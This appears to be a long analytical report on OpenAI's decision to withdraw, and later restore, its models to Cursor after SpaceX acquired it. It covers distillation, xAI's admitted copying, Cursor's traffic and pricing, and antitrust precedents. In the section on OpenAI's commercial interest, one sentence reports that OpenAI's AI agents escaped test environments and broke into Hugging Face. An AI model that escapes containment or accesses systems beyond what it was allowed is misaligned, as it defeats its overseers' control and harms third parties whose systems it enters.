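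Musk's quoted answers also don't establish how much xAI copied, when, or for which versions of Grok. Using a few thousand model outputs in an experiment would matter much less than copying systematically over several years. Still, Musk's "partly" is better evidence than anything OpenAI has offered about Twitter, because he was testifying against his own company's interest, in a case he had brought himself.

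Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) speculates that Musk may feel entitled to distil from ChatGPT because he helped start OpenAI and says that others stole it from him. Even if his charge of theft were true, this would be a weak defence, because stolen charitable assets would belong to the charity, not to xAI.

### How distillation works

Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the model they are training the student. In its simplest form, distillation has four steps:

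1. The developer collects a large number of prompts, such as questions, programming tasks or bug reports.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It discards the bad answers. For code, a computer can do much of this by running tests.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the answers that remain.

In the last step, the student sees a prompt and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the student so that the token the teacher actually wrote becomes more probable. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the training procedure tries to make this sum as small as possible:

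−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token the student gave a 10 per cent probability adds about 2.3 to the sum, and one it gave 90 per cent adds about 0.1. Over millions of answers, the student learns to write much like the teacher, including on prompts neither has seen before.

IDC (2026) points out that none of this requires the teacher's weights, the numbers set inside the model during training. OpenAI can therefore keep its models on its own computers and still lose some of what makes them valuable through the answers they give.

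Suppliers forbid this practice in their terms because a customer that trains a substitute on a model's answers gets part of the benefit of the supplier's development work for the price of the requests, and can then undercut the supplier. The expensive part of building a model is finding out how to get good answers from it, which takes research, failed experiments and a great deal of computing power. The supplier charges little for each answer because it expects to spread those costs over many customers for a long time.

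### What Cursor's traffic would add

A company that wants to distil OpenAI's models from outside has to think up useful prompts, pay for every answer, and avoid attention, since a few accounts sending millions of unusual requests may look suspicious. As Cursor's owner, SpaceX would find this much easier. Programmers bring real tasks to Cursor, their subscriptions help pay for the answers, and heavy traffic is normal. If SpaceX kept copies for training, OpenAI would probably see nothing odd in the requests.

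The material would also be better than most of what an outsider could collect. When a model works as a coding agent, the session record includes the files it opened, the changes it made, the tests that failed and what it tried next. A student model trained on whole sessions can learn both how to work through a job and what the finished code looks like. Sacra's *Cursor provides xAI developer edit dataset* argues that xAI badly needed a record of the edits programmers accept, because a model can't learn from posts on X how to repair a broken test or finish a function.

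SpaceX had told investors that it wanted this record of programmers' work. Much of the record has nothing to do with OpenAI, but that part is hard to separate from what OpenAI's models wrote. A programmer's correction to a suggestion from GPT-5.6 makes little sense without the suggestion, and even a session that uses only Grok may begin with files that GPT-5.6 wrote the day before. To obey a rule against training on OpenAI's outputs, Cursor would have to label which model wrote what, and the people training Grok would have to respect the labels. A company could break such a rule by accident, or do so deliberately and claim that it was careless.

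IDC concludes that the common ownership of Cursor and Grok gives OpenAI grounds to "assess" whether Cursor's access could produce training data for a competitor. That is surely right, but grounds to assess a risk are not enough to justify ending the contract.

### Are OpenAI's and xAI's terms alike?

OpenAI added in brackets that the terms xAI violated "are similar to xAI's own", but did not quote the clauses it meant. If xAI forbids its customers to build competing models with Grok's answers, it can hardly call OpenAI's rule unreasonable or say it didn't know such rules existed. But OpenAI's case doesn't depend on the similarity, since xAI could have broken OpenAI's terms whatever its own terms were.

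Two clauses that are "similar" in aim can also differ in what they forbid. One may forbid only training a competing model on the answers, while the other also forbids using them to test or grade one. Musk seemed to be describing testing or grading when he spoke of validation. The clauses may define a competing model differently, or only one may make an exception for small models that a customer uses only internally.

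The difference between standard terms and a negotiated contract probably matters more. xAI presumably used OpenAI's models under the standard terms any customer accepts when opening an account, while Cursor had a custom agreement. Such an agreement can restrict who may read the stored answers, require Cursor to delete them, and give OpenAI the right to inspect.

SpaceX also had far more to lose than xAI from being caught breaking OpenAI's terms. Particle.news mentions account bans and loss of access as possible penalties. Losing an account would not have hurt xAI much, since its own products ran on Grok. But SpaceX had just paid $60 billion for Cursor, which customers valued partly for its choice of models. The danger from Cursor may therefore be smaller than xAI's past disregard for the rules suggests.

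### From xAI to Cursor

OpenAI infers that SpaceX may train Grok on the OpenAI outputs that pass through Cursor. Its premises are that xAI trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, that xAI is now part of SpaceX, under the same controlling owner, and that it trains Grok together with Cursor. These premises have good support, but the conclusion is a prediction.

The prediction is reasonable because little had changed. Grok had benefited from distillation before and would benefit if it happened again. In the reported remarks from court, Musk defended the practice as normal and did not say that xAI had made a mistake and stopped. People are more likely to repeat something they see nothing wrong with. SpaceX also had a ready way to sell the results. Grok 4.5, the first product of the joint training, was available in Cursor on every plan, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying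 models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*.

Cursor's own record is the best evidence that the past breaches don't justify OpenAI's decision. OpenAI's answers had been passing through Cursor's servers for nearly four years. Since late 2025 Cursor had also been training its own coding model, Composer, so it had a motive to copy those answers long before SpaceX bought it. OpenAI still kept supplying Cursor, and did not accuse it of anything when giving notice. If OpenAI was right to trust Cursor during that time, supplying a customer that trains models can't be dangerous in itself.

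Truell still had good reason to keep OpenAI's trust, but he had become an executive in a company that Musk controls, so Musk could now give Cursor's staff orders. OpenAI could think well of the people at Cursor and still doubt that they would make the final decisions about the data.

### Is distillation too common to hold against xAI?

Musk defended distillation by saying that everybody does it. Semafor agrees that it is common but says it is becoming less accepted, and that the United States has accused China of industrial espionage over it. OpenAI had objected to distillation before the quarrel over Cursor. It had accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

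If Musk is right about the industry, xAI's conduct looks less unusual, but OpenAI has just as much reason to worry. A supplier deciding whether to sell to SpaceX needs to know how likely SpaceX is to copy its model, and the fact that other customers might do it too is little comfort. Musk meant his remark as an excuse, but it gives OpenAI more reason to expect that his companies would do it again.

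The remark hurts OpenAI's case more on consistency. If AI companies generally distil one another's models, OpenAI may well have other customers that do so, and it needs a reason for treating SpaceX differently. Its best reason is that few customers own both a leading model and a popular tool through which OpenAI's answers pass, and that Musk has acknowledged distillation under oath while others have only been accused of it. That distinction seems fair to me, though it rests on SpaceX's position and the xAI admission, and hardly at all on Twitter.

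### Would stricter terms have been enough?

When the 12 November deadline arrived, OpenAI extended it instead of cutting Cursor off, according to Constantin. The new agreement followed on 2 December. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) confirms that the deal covers the GPT-6 family and expands access to the Astra models. OpenAI said the agreement strengthens protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and that "important technical progress" by the two companies had made it possible.

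The facts had not changed since August. Twitter had cut off the data, xAI had trained on OpenAI's outputs, and Musk still controlled SpaceX. Yet OpenAI agreed to supply even Astra, the model it had been most anxious about. It evidently did not regard the old breaches as a bar to doing business with SpaceX, provided the terms were right.

OpenAI might not have been able to get those terms in August. The technical work may have taken months, and SpaceX may have agreed to the protections only because it was about to lose the models. Negotiating first was also risky because OpenAI's right to cancel was due to expire. But OpenAI could have announced in August that it would stay if SpaceX accepted certain controls. Its public statement contained no such offer, though it may have made one privately.

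OpenAI's announcement did not describe the technical work, but several measures would address the risk. Cursor could store OpenAI's answers where the people training Grok can't reach them and delete them after a short time, with an outside auditor checking the logs. OpenAI could also put rare, harmless patterns into some answers and later test whether Grok reproduces them. This might reveal copying after it happened, although a careful developer could filter the patterns out. With measures like these, OpenAI would have less need to take Musk's companies at their word, so it wouldn't need to trust him any more than it did in August.

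### OpenAI's commercial interest

The documented reasons for the notice are those OpenAI gave in its public statement: its distrust of SpaceX, the limited time it had to cancel, and its responsibility for how people use Astra. The statement doesn't prove that these reasons motivated its executives. On the last reason, Engadget reports that OpenAI had slowed Astra's development after its AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. That makes a new concern with control believable, although the failure was OpenAI's own and not a customer's.

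OpenAI may have wanted to move programmers to Codex, but that motive is inferred from its position in the market. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* notes that OpenAI did not present the decision as a competitive one. Sacra describes how Anthropic went from selling the model inside Cursor to owning the programmer's whole workflow with Claude Code, and writes that OpenAI pushed Codex in the same direction. A company with that ambition has less reason to keep supplying a competing tool.

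However, OpenAI could not count on profiting from the cutoff. If a Codex subscriber were worth four times as much to OpenAI as a programmer who uses its models through Cursor, more than a quarter of those programmers would have to move to Codex for OpenAI to gain. The others could stay with Cursor and use Claude, for which Anthropic had promised more computing power, according to Reuters. Giving the longest possible notice also gave programmers less reason to move at once, though withholding new models gave them more.

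State of AI argues that Anthropic's own terms should have led it to leave Cursor too, and that it stayed because it needed SpaceX's computing power. If that is right, two suppliers facing a similar risk made different choices, and it is reasonable to suspect that business considerations influenced OpenAI's as well. But OpenAI also had an admission that xAI had trained on OpenAI's models, and Anthropic may have had no such admission about its own.

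OpenAI may have given notice mainly to get a better contract. The December agreement fits that explanation, but the result of a negotiation is poor evidence of what either side intended at the start. Personal hostility may also have played a part, three months after a bitter trial. OpenAI could have had either motive and still feared distillation.

### xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI

Musk's side had made a similar charge against OpenAI in September 2025, when xAI sued it for stealing trade secrets. xAI claimed that OpenAI had hired away its employees and encouraged them to bring confidential information, including source code. If xAI had proved this, OpenAI's complaints about the misuse of its own technology would have sounded hypocritical.

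Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time. People may take secrets with them when they change jobs, but their departure alone doesn't show that the new employer asked for any.

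The amended complaint concentrated on Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer at xAI. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Lin dismissed it on 15 June because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information about Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done so. The central reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), was that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

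This time the dismissal was with prejudice, so xAI can't bring the same claims again. Lin thought it would be "futile" to continue, and MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026) adds that xAI had not fixed the faults in its earlier complaint. Lin was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to decide whether the facts xAI alleged, if true, would amount to a violation of the law by OpenAI. She found that they would not, without weighing evidence of what OpenAI actually did.

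OpenAI's charge against xAI rests on an admission by Musk, who controls xAI, but xAI's charge against OpenAI failed before trial. xAI could appeal the ruling to a federal appeals court, usually within 30 days of the judgment, but it is unclear whether it did.

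## How much does Cursor lose without OpenAI's models?

If Michael Truell's figure is right, Cursor could have lost OpenAI's models and kept about 95 per cent of its traffic. The greater danger was losing customers who insist on a GPT model, because a programmer's own OpenAI account can't fully replace what Cursor supplied. The models apparently stayed, and Cursor's main loss was the new ones that OpenAI withheld during the autumn.

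### What the 5 per cent measures

About an hour after OpenAI announced its decision on X, Truell wrote there that OpenAI models "serve about 5% of Cursor user traffic". *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces his post. The figure is a share of traffic, not of users or revenue. Tom's Guide changed the phrase to "model traffic", which means much the same.

Truell did not define "traffic". He most likely meant requests, but he could have meant tokens, and a long agent task uses far more tokens than a quick question. He may also have counted automatic completion, which runs on Cursor's own models and can send a request whenever a programmer pauses. If he did, OpenAI's share of chat and agent work was higher than 5 per cent.

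The figure also doesn't show how many people would have noticed the loss. Granda put Cursor's daily users at more than a million in April. If they all used Cursor equally, 5 per cent of the traffic could come from 50,000 people who used only GPT models, or from a million people who each sent one request in twenty to GPT. The 50,000 might well leave Cursor, but most of the million would probably just pick another model.

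OpenAI's share of customer spending is even harder to estimate. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, points out that a leading OpenAI model can account for much of the bill even if it handles few tokens. In Cursor's *Models & Pricing* on 23 November, new input and output tokens cost eight times as much for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Composer 2.5, and a fifth less than for Claude Opus 5. If Sol handled 5 per cent of these tokens, its share of spending would be about 30 per cent with Composer handling the rest, or about 4 per cent with Claude Opus 5 handling the rest.

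Cursor would have lost much less profit than revenue. In November it charged the makers' published prices for outside models, "with no markup", and added a small fee only on business plans. Unless OpenAI gave it a discount, Cursor earned almost nothing when an individual subscriber used a GPT model, so its main risk was that the subscriber would cancel.

Truell gave the five per cent figure while reassuring customers, so he had reason to choose a measure that made the loss look small. Gear Live (2026) concluded that less would break than the headline suggested "if Cursor's own numbers hold". But the figure isn't implausible, even though Zeff described Cursor as one of OpenAI's largest customers, because five per cent of a very large amount of traffic can still be a large order.

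### Who handles the other 95 per cent?

Claude surely handles a good part of the rest, but Cursor also runs Grok and Composer. Google's Gemini probably accounts for little of it. Cursor told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that it had left Gemini out of some usage statistics because programmers hardly used it. IDC wrote in early September that Grok 4.6 had gained "meaningful adoption" in Cursor, although the model was only three weeks old and IDC gave no number.

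Some programmers on business plans may also have used GPT without knowing it, because Cursor Router hides its choice of model by default. In November the router needed Grok 4.6 and at least one of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5. If OpenAI had left and Cursor had kept this rule, a company that blocked Claude Opus 5 would have lost the router.

For most programmers, Claude was probably the closest substitute. In the statistics that The Pragmatic Engineer discusses, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 cost the same per accepted line of code, while Composer cost about a fifth as much. These are older models, and cost per line doesn't measure how hard the work was. Still, a programmer who lost access to GPT might not have had to pay more.

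### Why large customers might care more

A business can't always switch models as easily as a single programmer can. It may have tested one model on its own code, written its instructions around that model and had its security staff approve it. Administrators can also block models in Cursor, so an employee who loses GPT may not be allowed to use Claude or Grok.

Cursor's November price list shows how such rules limit customers' choice of models. A customer that must keep its data in the United States could use GPT-5.6 but not Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5.1 met that requirement, but Anthropic stores its prompts and answers, which some businesses don't allow. The list shows neither obstacle for Claude Opus 5.5 or Grok 4.7, so most of these customers would have had an alternative. But a business that insisted on GPT might have moved all its programmers to another tool, even if GPT handled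 only a small part of their work.

### One programmer with an OpenAI key

Suppose a programmer on Cursor's $30-a-month Premium plan uses GPT-5.6 Sol for chat and agent tasks and relies on autocomplete while typing. OpenAI then stops supplying Cursor, and the programmer enters a personal OpenAI API key.

Cursor's code completion is unaffected because it never used GPT, but programmers have to use another model for any remote agent task.

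| Function in Cursor | Does it use the OpenAI key? | Who charges for the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat in the desktop app | Yes, if Cursor supports the chosen model | OpenAI |
| Agent in the desktop app | Yes, if Cursor supports the chosen model | OpenAI |
| Automatic completion | No | Cursor |
| Automatic choice of model | No | Cursor |
| Remote agents and scheduled tasks | No | Cursor |
| Command-line tool | No | Cursor |

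The division comes from OpenAI's help page and Cursor's *Bring your own API key*. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Please describe how OpenAI keys is working*, Cursor also charges for inserting code from a chat answer into a file.

Using the key changes who bills the programmer more than it changes the amount. Suppose the chat and local agent work uses 10 million tokens of new input, 50 million of stored input and 1 million of output in a month. At November's prices, that costs $40 + $20 + $20 = $80, excluding a small surcharge for storing input. Before the cutoff, the programmer would have paid Cursor this $80 on top of its subscription. With the key, the programmer pays it to OpenAI, even with a ChatGPT subscription.

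An employer on a business plan would pay Cursor another $15.25, because Cursor's fee of $0.25 per million tokens applies to GPT-5.6 Sol even when the customer uses its own API key.

However, the key may not work with Sol. On 23 November Cursor limited OpenAI keys to "standard, non-reasoning chat models", but its price list describes Sol as a reasoning model, one that works through a problem before answering. In July a user reported in the forum thread *This model does not support custom API* that GPT-5.6 failed with a custom key and gave the error in the thread's title. Cursor's instructions may have been out of date, and the user's error may have been temporary, but programmers had reason to test OpenAI's suggested workaround before relying on it.

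Even where the key works, it has two drawbacks:

- While it is switched on, Cursor blocks requests to Composer and Grok, according to a reply in *Bad request error when using cursor models with openai api key enabled*. The programmer has to switch it off to use them.
- Cursor's "Zero Data Retention" policy, meant for customers who don't want anyone to keep their code, no longer applies. OpenAI's privacy rules apply instead. Cursor advises teams that depend on its policy to use the models it supplies.

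For a business with strict privacy rules, moving to Claude inside Cursor might therefore be easier than keeping GPT through its own account.

OpenAI's August notice covered only the models it supplied to Cursor, so it did not end access for programmers using their own OpenAI keys. Those keys might also have given access to newer OpenAI models, if Cursor's software accepted those models. OpenAI warned that Cursor might change what the keys could do.

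The programmer could also move the agent tasks to OpenAI's Codex extension and keep Cursor for completion. The extension accepts an eligible ChatGPT subscription, which may cost less than paying per token. But new models can be late to arrive in the extension. According to a reply in *Cannot use GPT 5.6 extension on cursor IDE*, Cursor gets extensions from Open VSX, a public catalogue that can lag behind Microsoft's. The user who started that thread found GPT-5.6 in Cursor's own menu but not in the Codex extension.

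### Why Anthropic offered more computing power

Anthropic's Tom Brown promised extra computing power for Claude, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. This would help Cursor serve programmers who switched from GPT, since a model needs more chips to answer more requests without delays or tighter limits. It is unclear how much extra capacity Brown meant.

Anthropic competed with SpaceX's AI products but also rented computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. The State of AI describes the company as "supplier, customer and tenant at the same time".

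The sums suggest that Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX mattered more than its sales to Cursor. Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year, while the highest June estimate of Cursor's annual revenue was $4 billion. Even if Cursor had spent all of that revenue on Anthropic's models, it would have covered little more than a quarter of the computing bill. SpaceX had just as much reason to avoid a quarrel, because it would have to find another tenant if Anthropic left.

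IDC also suspects that Anthropic stayed for the computing power. It notes that Anthropic restricted Claude in Windsurf, another coding tool, when OpenAI moved to buy Windsurf. IDC's inference is reasonable, but Anthropic also had a simpler motive to stay. If programmers in Cursor could no longer choose GPT, many would choose Claude.

Anthropic's support made OpenAI's departure easier for Cursor to survive, but it would also have made Cursor more dependent on a company that sells a competing product. If Anthropic had left too, Cursor would have had to rely on its own models, Gemini, and less widely used models from Meta and Chinese developers. IDC expected Cursor's dependence on Anthropic to put more pressure on SpaceX to improve Grok.

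### What changed between September and December

Until the agreement of 2 December, OpenAI's freeze on new models put Cursor behind at least one competitor. GitHub's *How model pricing works* lists GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna and two GPT-6.1 models for its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. On 23 November, Cursor's price list still ended at GPT-5.6. A programmer who wanted the latest GPT model had a reason to leave Cursor, even though the older ones still worked there.

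On OpenAI's price list for large organisations, GPT-6 Sol also costs half as much as the older GPT-5.6 Sol, at $2 per million tokens of new input and $10 per million tokens of output. At those rates, the programmer in the example would pay $40 a month instead of $80 if the new model used the same number of tokens.

Cursor also gave customers reasons to use outside models less. By November it was selling new subscriptions as part of The X Subscription, which combines Grok, Cursor and X. The paid plans include a weekly allowance for Grok and Composer, but customers pay extra for every request to GPT, Claude or Gemini. The $8 plan excludes outside models and doesn't let customers use their own API keys. Existing customers could keep their old plans, which also included an allowance for outside models.

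By then Cursor's flagship model was Grok 4.7, which it had trained with SpaceX. Grok 4.7 cost $2 for new input, the same as GPT-6 Sol, and $6 for output, less than a third of what GPT-5.6 Sol cost. Because of the lower price and the weekly allowance, many new subscribers would probably have used Grok even if OpenAI had never given notice. The notice may therefore have had little to do with any drop in OpenAI's share of Cursor's traffic after August.

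IDC expected Codex to benefit because Cursor had been one of the best alternatives for using OpenAI's models, but it wrote this six days after the notice and gave no count of programmers who had switched. No known figures from September to early December show how many customers Cursor lost or gained, how its revenue changed, or how many programmers moved to Codex or Copilot. GPT-5.6 remained available in Cursor, so such figures would have reflected only the effects of the announcement and the lack of OpenAI's newer models.

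## May an AI company withdraw its models when a rival buys the customer?

In June 2025 Anthropic treated Windsurf, another coding tool, much as OpenAI later said it would treat Cursor, but Anthropic gave far less warning and acted before any sale had closed. US antitrust law very probably permits such a withdrawal. It lets companies choose their customers unless they have a monopoly or are close to getting one, and OpenAI has strong competitors in coding models.

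### How Windsurf lost Claude

Windsurf made a code editor much like Cursor. In May 2025 it gave OpenAI an exclusive period to buy it for $3 billion, according to Garfinkle (2025), in *OpenAI’s $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*. A few weeks later, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice before withdrawing nearly all the capacity it supplied directly for its Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

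Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf wrote before Cognition bought the company, describes the consequences. Windsurf could get some Claude capacity from other companies, but not enough. It removed free and trial users' access to the models unless they supplied their own API key, and cut its rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage programmers to use it. Windsurf said it had been willing to pay Anthropic throughout.

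Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the company cut Windsurf's access because selling Claude to OpenAI would be "odd", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. But Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out, despite its headline, that Windsurf was still independent as far as outsiders knew.

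The sale never happened, and OpenAI confirmed on 11 July that its exclusivity had expired. Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) reports that Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its founders and some of their staff. On 14 July Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, announced that it would buy the rest. VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition, makers of Devin* quotes Windsurf's interim chief executive from the announcement: "We're friends with Anthropic again." Paying users regained access to Claude on 16 July. Anthropic is unlikely to have solved its chip shortage in those few days, so the prospective buyer probably mattered more than the shortage.

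| | Windsurf, 2025 | Cursor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who was buying? | OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor | SpaceX, OpenAI's competitor |
| Had the sale closed? | No | Yes, two weeks earlier |
| Notice | Less than a week | 76 days |
| Ground given | Anthropic did not want to sell to OpenAI and was short of computing power | OpenAI did not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms |
| Outcome | Access returned after about six weeks | New agreement after about three months |

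OpenAI treated Cursor's users much better than Anthropic treated Windsurf's. It also waited until the buyer had taken over, and it had a contractual right that applied to exactly this event. But Anthropic's reason was simpler. It objected to having OpenAI as a customer at all, so it did not need to predict that OpenAI would break any rule.

Anthropic has not applied that objection to everyone. VentureBeat reported that in 2025 Kaplan named Cursor as the kind of lasting partner Anthropic preferred. Anthropic kept supplying Cursor after SpaceX bought it.

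### When Anthropic cut off OpenAI

Anthropic also withdrew OpenAI's own access to Claude, on 1 August 2025. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic had found OpenAI engineers using its coding agent, Claude Code, while testing GPT-5, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". Those terms forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing products.

The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI described this as standard benchmarking. Its spokesperson called Anthropic's decision to cut off access disappointing but said OpenAI respected it, and noted that OpenAI had not cut off Anthropic in return. Anthropic said it would still allow access for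 benchmarking and safety tests, but did not make clear whether OpenAI would get it.

In that dispute the supplier accused the customer itself of a breach, which is a more direct ground than OpenAI had against Cursor. The episode is also a little awkward for OpenAI because its defence, that everyone in the industry tests competitors' models, is close to Musk's remark in court about validation. However, Musk also admitted to training, while the reports about OpenAI describe only testing.

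### The right to refuse a customer

Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the relevant US law, forbids a company to monopolise a market or try to. Having a monopoly and charging monopoly prices are both legal. Monopolisation requires monopoly power and conduct that gains or keeps it by means other than a better product, good management or luck. Otherwise, a company acting alone may deal with whomever it likes.

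In one of the few exceptions, a 1951 case, the Supreme Court ruled against a newspaper with a near-monopoly on local news and advertising in Lorain, Ohio. The newspaper had refused to sell space to businesses that also advertised on a new radio station. OpenAI would have come closer to this if it had threatened to cut off any customer that also used Grok. It made no such threat to Cursor, which had offered xAI's models alongside OpenAI's for more than a year.

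The exception that fits Cursor best comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985). Aspen, a Colorado resort, had four ski mountains, three owned by Aspen Skiing and the fourth by Aspen Highlands. In almost every season since 1962, visitors had been able to buy a six-day ticket covering all the mountains then open, and the companies usually divided the revenue by how many people skied on each mountain.

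For the 1978–79 season Ski Co. offered Highlands a fixed 12.5 per cent, well below its usual share. One of Ski Co.'s directors later admitted arguing for an offer that Highlands could not accept. When Highlands turned it down, Ski Co. ended the joint ticket and then refused to sell Highlands any lift tickets, even at the full retail price. An official explained that "we will not support our competition". Highlands' share of the market fell from 20.5 to 13.1 per cent in two seasons.

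A jury found that Ski Co. had monopolised skiing in Aspen, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Ski Co. had turned away customers who were ready to pay its price, and it could not name any gain in efficiency that made up for this. The jury could therefore conclude that Ski Co. had accepted a short-term loss to weaken its competitor in the long term.

Nineteen years later, the U.S. Supreme Court kept that exception narrow in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). A federal statute required Verizon, New York's established local telephone company, to open its network to competitors. A law firm that got its telephone service from one competitor, AT&T, sued Verizon, claiming that it had filled competitors' orders late or not at all to keep them out of the market.

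The Court held that this was not an antitrust violation. Verizon had never chosen to share its network, so the Court could not infer its motives from its reluctance. Ski Co., by contrast, had abandoned an arrangement it had entered freely and presumably profited from. It had also refused to sell something it already sold to the public, while Verizon had to build new systems solely to give competitors access. The Court placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of what section 2 forbids.

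Some lower courts recognize a further exception for "essential facilities", things a competitor can't do without and can't reasonably build. In *Trinko* the Supreme Court neither accepted nor rejected this doctrine, but said it serves no purpose where the competitor already has access.

Lawyers disagree about how much of the *Aspen* exception is left. Kanter (2026), in *Antitrust for the AI Era*, quotes *Viamedia*, a 2020 appeals ruling in which Comcast argued that *Trinko* had ended claims of this kind. The judges replied that *Trinko* "said just the opposite", and compared Comcast's long cooperation with Viamedia to the joint ticket in *Aspen*. On the other side, *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (2022), an article in the Yale Law Journal, calls the present standard "virtually impossible to satisfy" and argues that the law may need to change.

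A recent Apple case supports the pessimists. Apple stopped sharing data from an old heart-rate algorithm with outside app developers, and one of them sued. According to Network Law Review, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, treated this as a refusal to deal and found that none of the narrow exceptions applied. JD Supra's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Defeat Of Heart Rate Data Monopolization Claims* notes that the court started from *Trinko*'s rule that there is no general duty to deal. If Cursor had sued OpenAI in California, where OpenAI is based, the trial judge would have had to follow that ruling.

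### Would Cursor have had a case?

Cursor would probably have failed at the first step, which was to show that OpenAI had monopoly power or a dangerous probability of gaining it. In *Aspen* the Supreme Court quoted the legal scholar Robert Bork, who thought the law should attack this kind of conduct only when the company has "perhaps 80 or 90 percent" of the market. That figure isn't a legal threshold, but OpenAI is far below it in the relevant business. Fideres' *The A.I. Boom Is Following a Familiar Script* reports that Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in companies' use of models through an API and leads in code generation. The 2025 figures come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, so the exact shares deserve some caution.

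*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of how AI suppliers might shut out competitors, counts three major providers of models to businesses. Unless they conspire, sharing a market doesn't make them monopolists under section 2. Cursor could have claimed that GPT models form a separate market, but courts seldom accept a market that consists of one company's product, and Cursor's own figure of about 5 per cent of traffic would have made the argument harder.

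A claim based on essential facilities would also have failed, because Cursor still had several other models and programmers could reach some of OpenAI's models through their own accounts.

The history between the two companies would have helped Cursor more. OpenAI had supplied Cursor voluntarily for nearly four years and risked losing revenue from one of its largest customers. It was also refusing Cursor something it sold to almost any developer who opened an account. On both points, Cursor's position resembles Highlands' much more than that of Verizon's competitors.

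However, Highlands was the same company before and after Ski Co. ended the joint ticket, while Cursor had a new owner and had agreed in advance that OpenAI could leave if its ownership changed. A court would find it hard to treat OpenAI's use of that right as a sign that it was sacrificing profit to destroy a competitor.

OpenAI also had an ordinary business reason to refuse the sale, which was to prevent a competitor from copying its product. The trial court in *Aspen* instructed the jury that a refusal is lawful if there are valid business reasons for it. Cursor could have answered that this reason was a pretext and that OpenAI wanted to move programmers to Codex. But wanting to win customers is not unlawful in itself, and OpenAI's motive would hardly matter if it lacked monopoly power.

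The *Aspen* record shows how a court might have tested OpenAI's sincerity. Ski Co. complained that nobody could reliably count the skiers on each mountain, but it refused Highlands' offer to pay an independent accounting firm to do it, which made the complaint look like an excuse. OpenAI's stated fear would also have looked weaker if SpaceX had offered outside audits of how it used OpenAI's answers and OpenAI had refused them without a good explanation. But OpenAI accepted new protections in December and resumed full supply, which suggests that the fear was at least part of its reason.

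A programmer who lost GPT inside Cursor would have had an even harder case than the company. Three justices in *Trinko* would have dismissed the suit because the law firm was only a customer of the competitor that Verizon had allegedly harmed. The majority did not decide that point.

There is no known lawsuit, formal complaint or regulator's statement about OpenAI's withdrawal from Cursor. Cursor has had little reason to sue or complain since the December agreement. It could in principle still sue over the newer models it went without in the autumn, but that dispute would more likely be about the contract, which is not public.

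### Europe's switching rules

The European Union's Data Act includes rules on switching cloud providers that took effect in September 2025. Constantin observed in August that these rules protect customers who choose to leave a provider but not those whose provider cuts them off.

That follows from the problem the law was meant to solve. A business that keeps its data and software with one cloud company may find it slow and expensive to move, and the cloud company has an incentive to keep it that way. The Data Act therefore requires providers to let customers leave, help them transfer their data, and phase out the fees for doing so. A provider may not demand more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch. This limit restricts how long the provider can hold the customer, but doesn't set how long a provider must keep serving a customer it no longer wants.

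The rules would have done little for Cursor even if they worked in both directions, because they help a customer take its own data elsewhere. Cursor could already send its requests to another model within minutes. It stood to lose OpenAI's model, which no customer has a right to take with it. It is also debatable whether selling a model's answers through an API counts as the kind of cloud service the law covers.

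### Should suppliers have a duty to deal?

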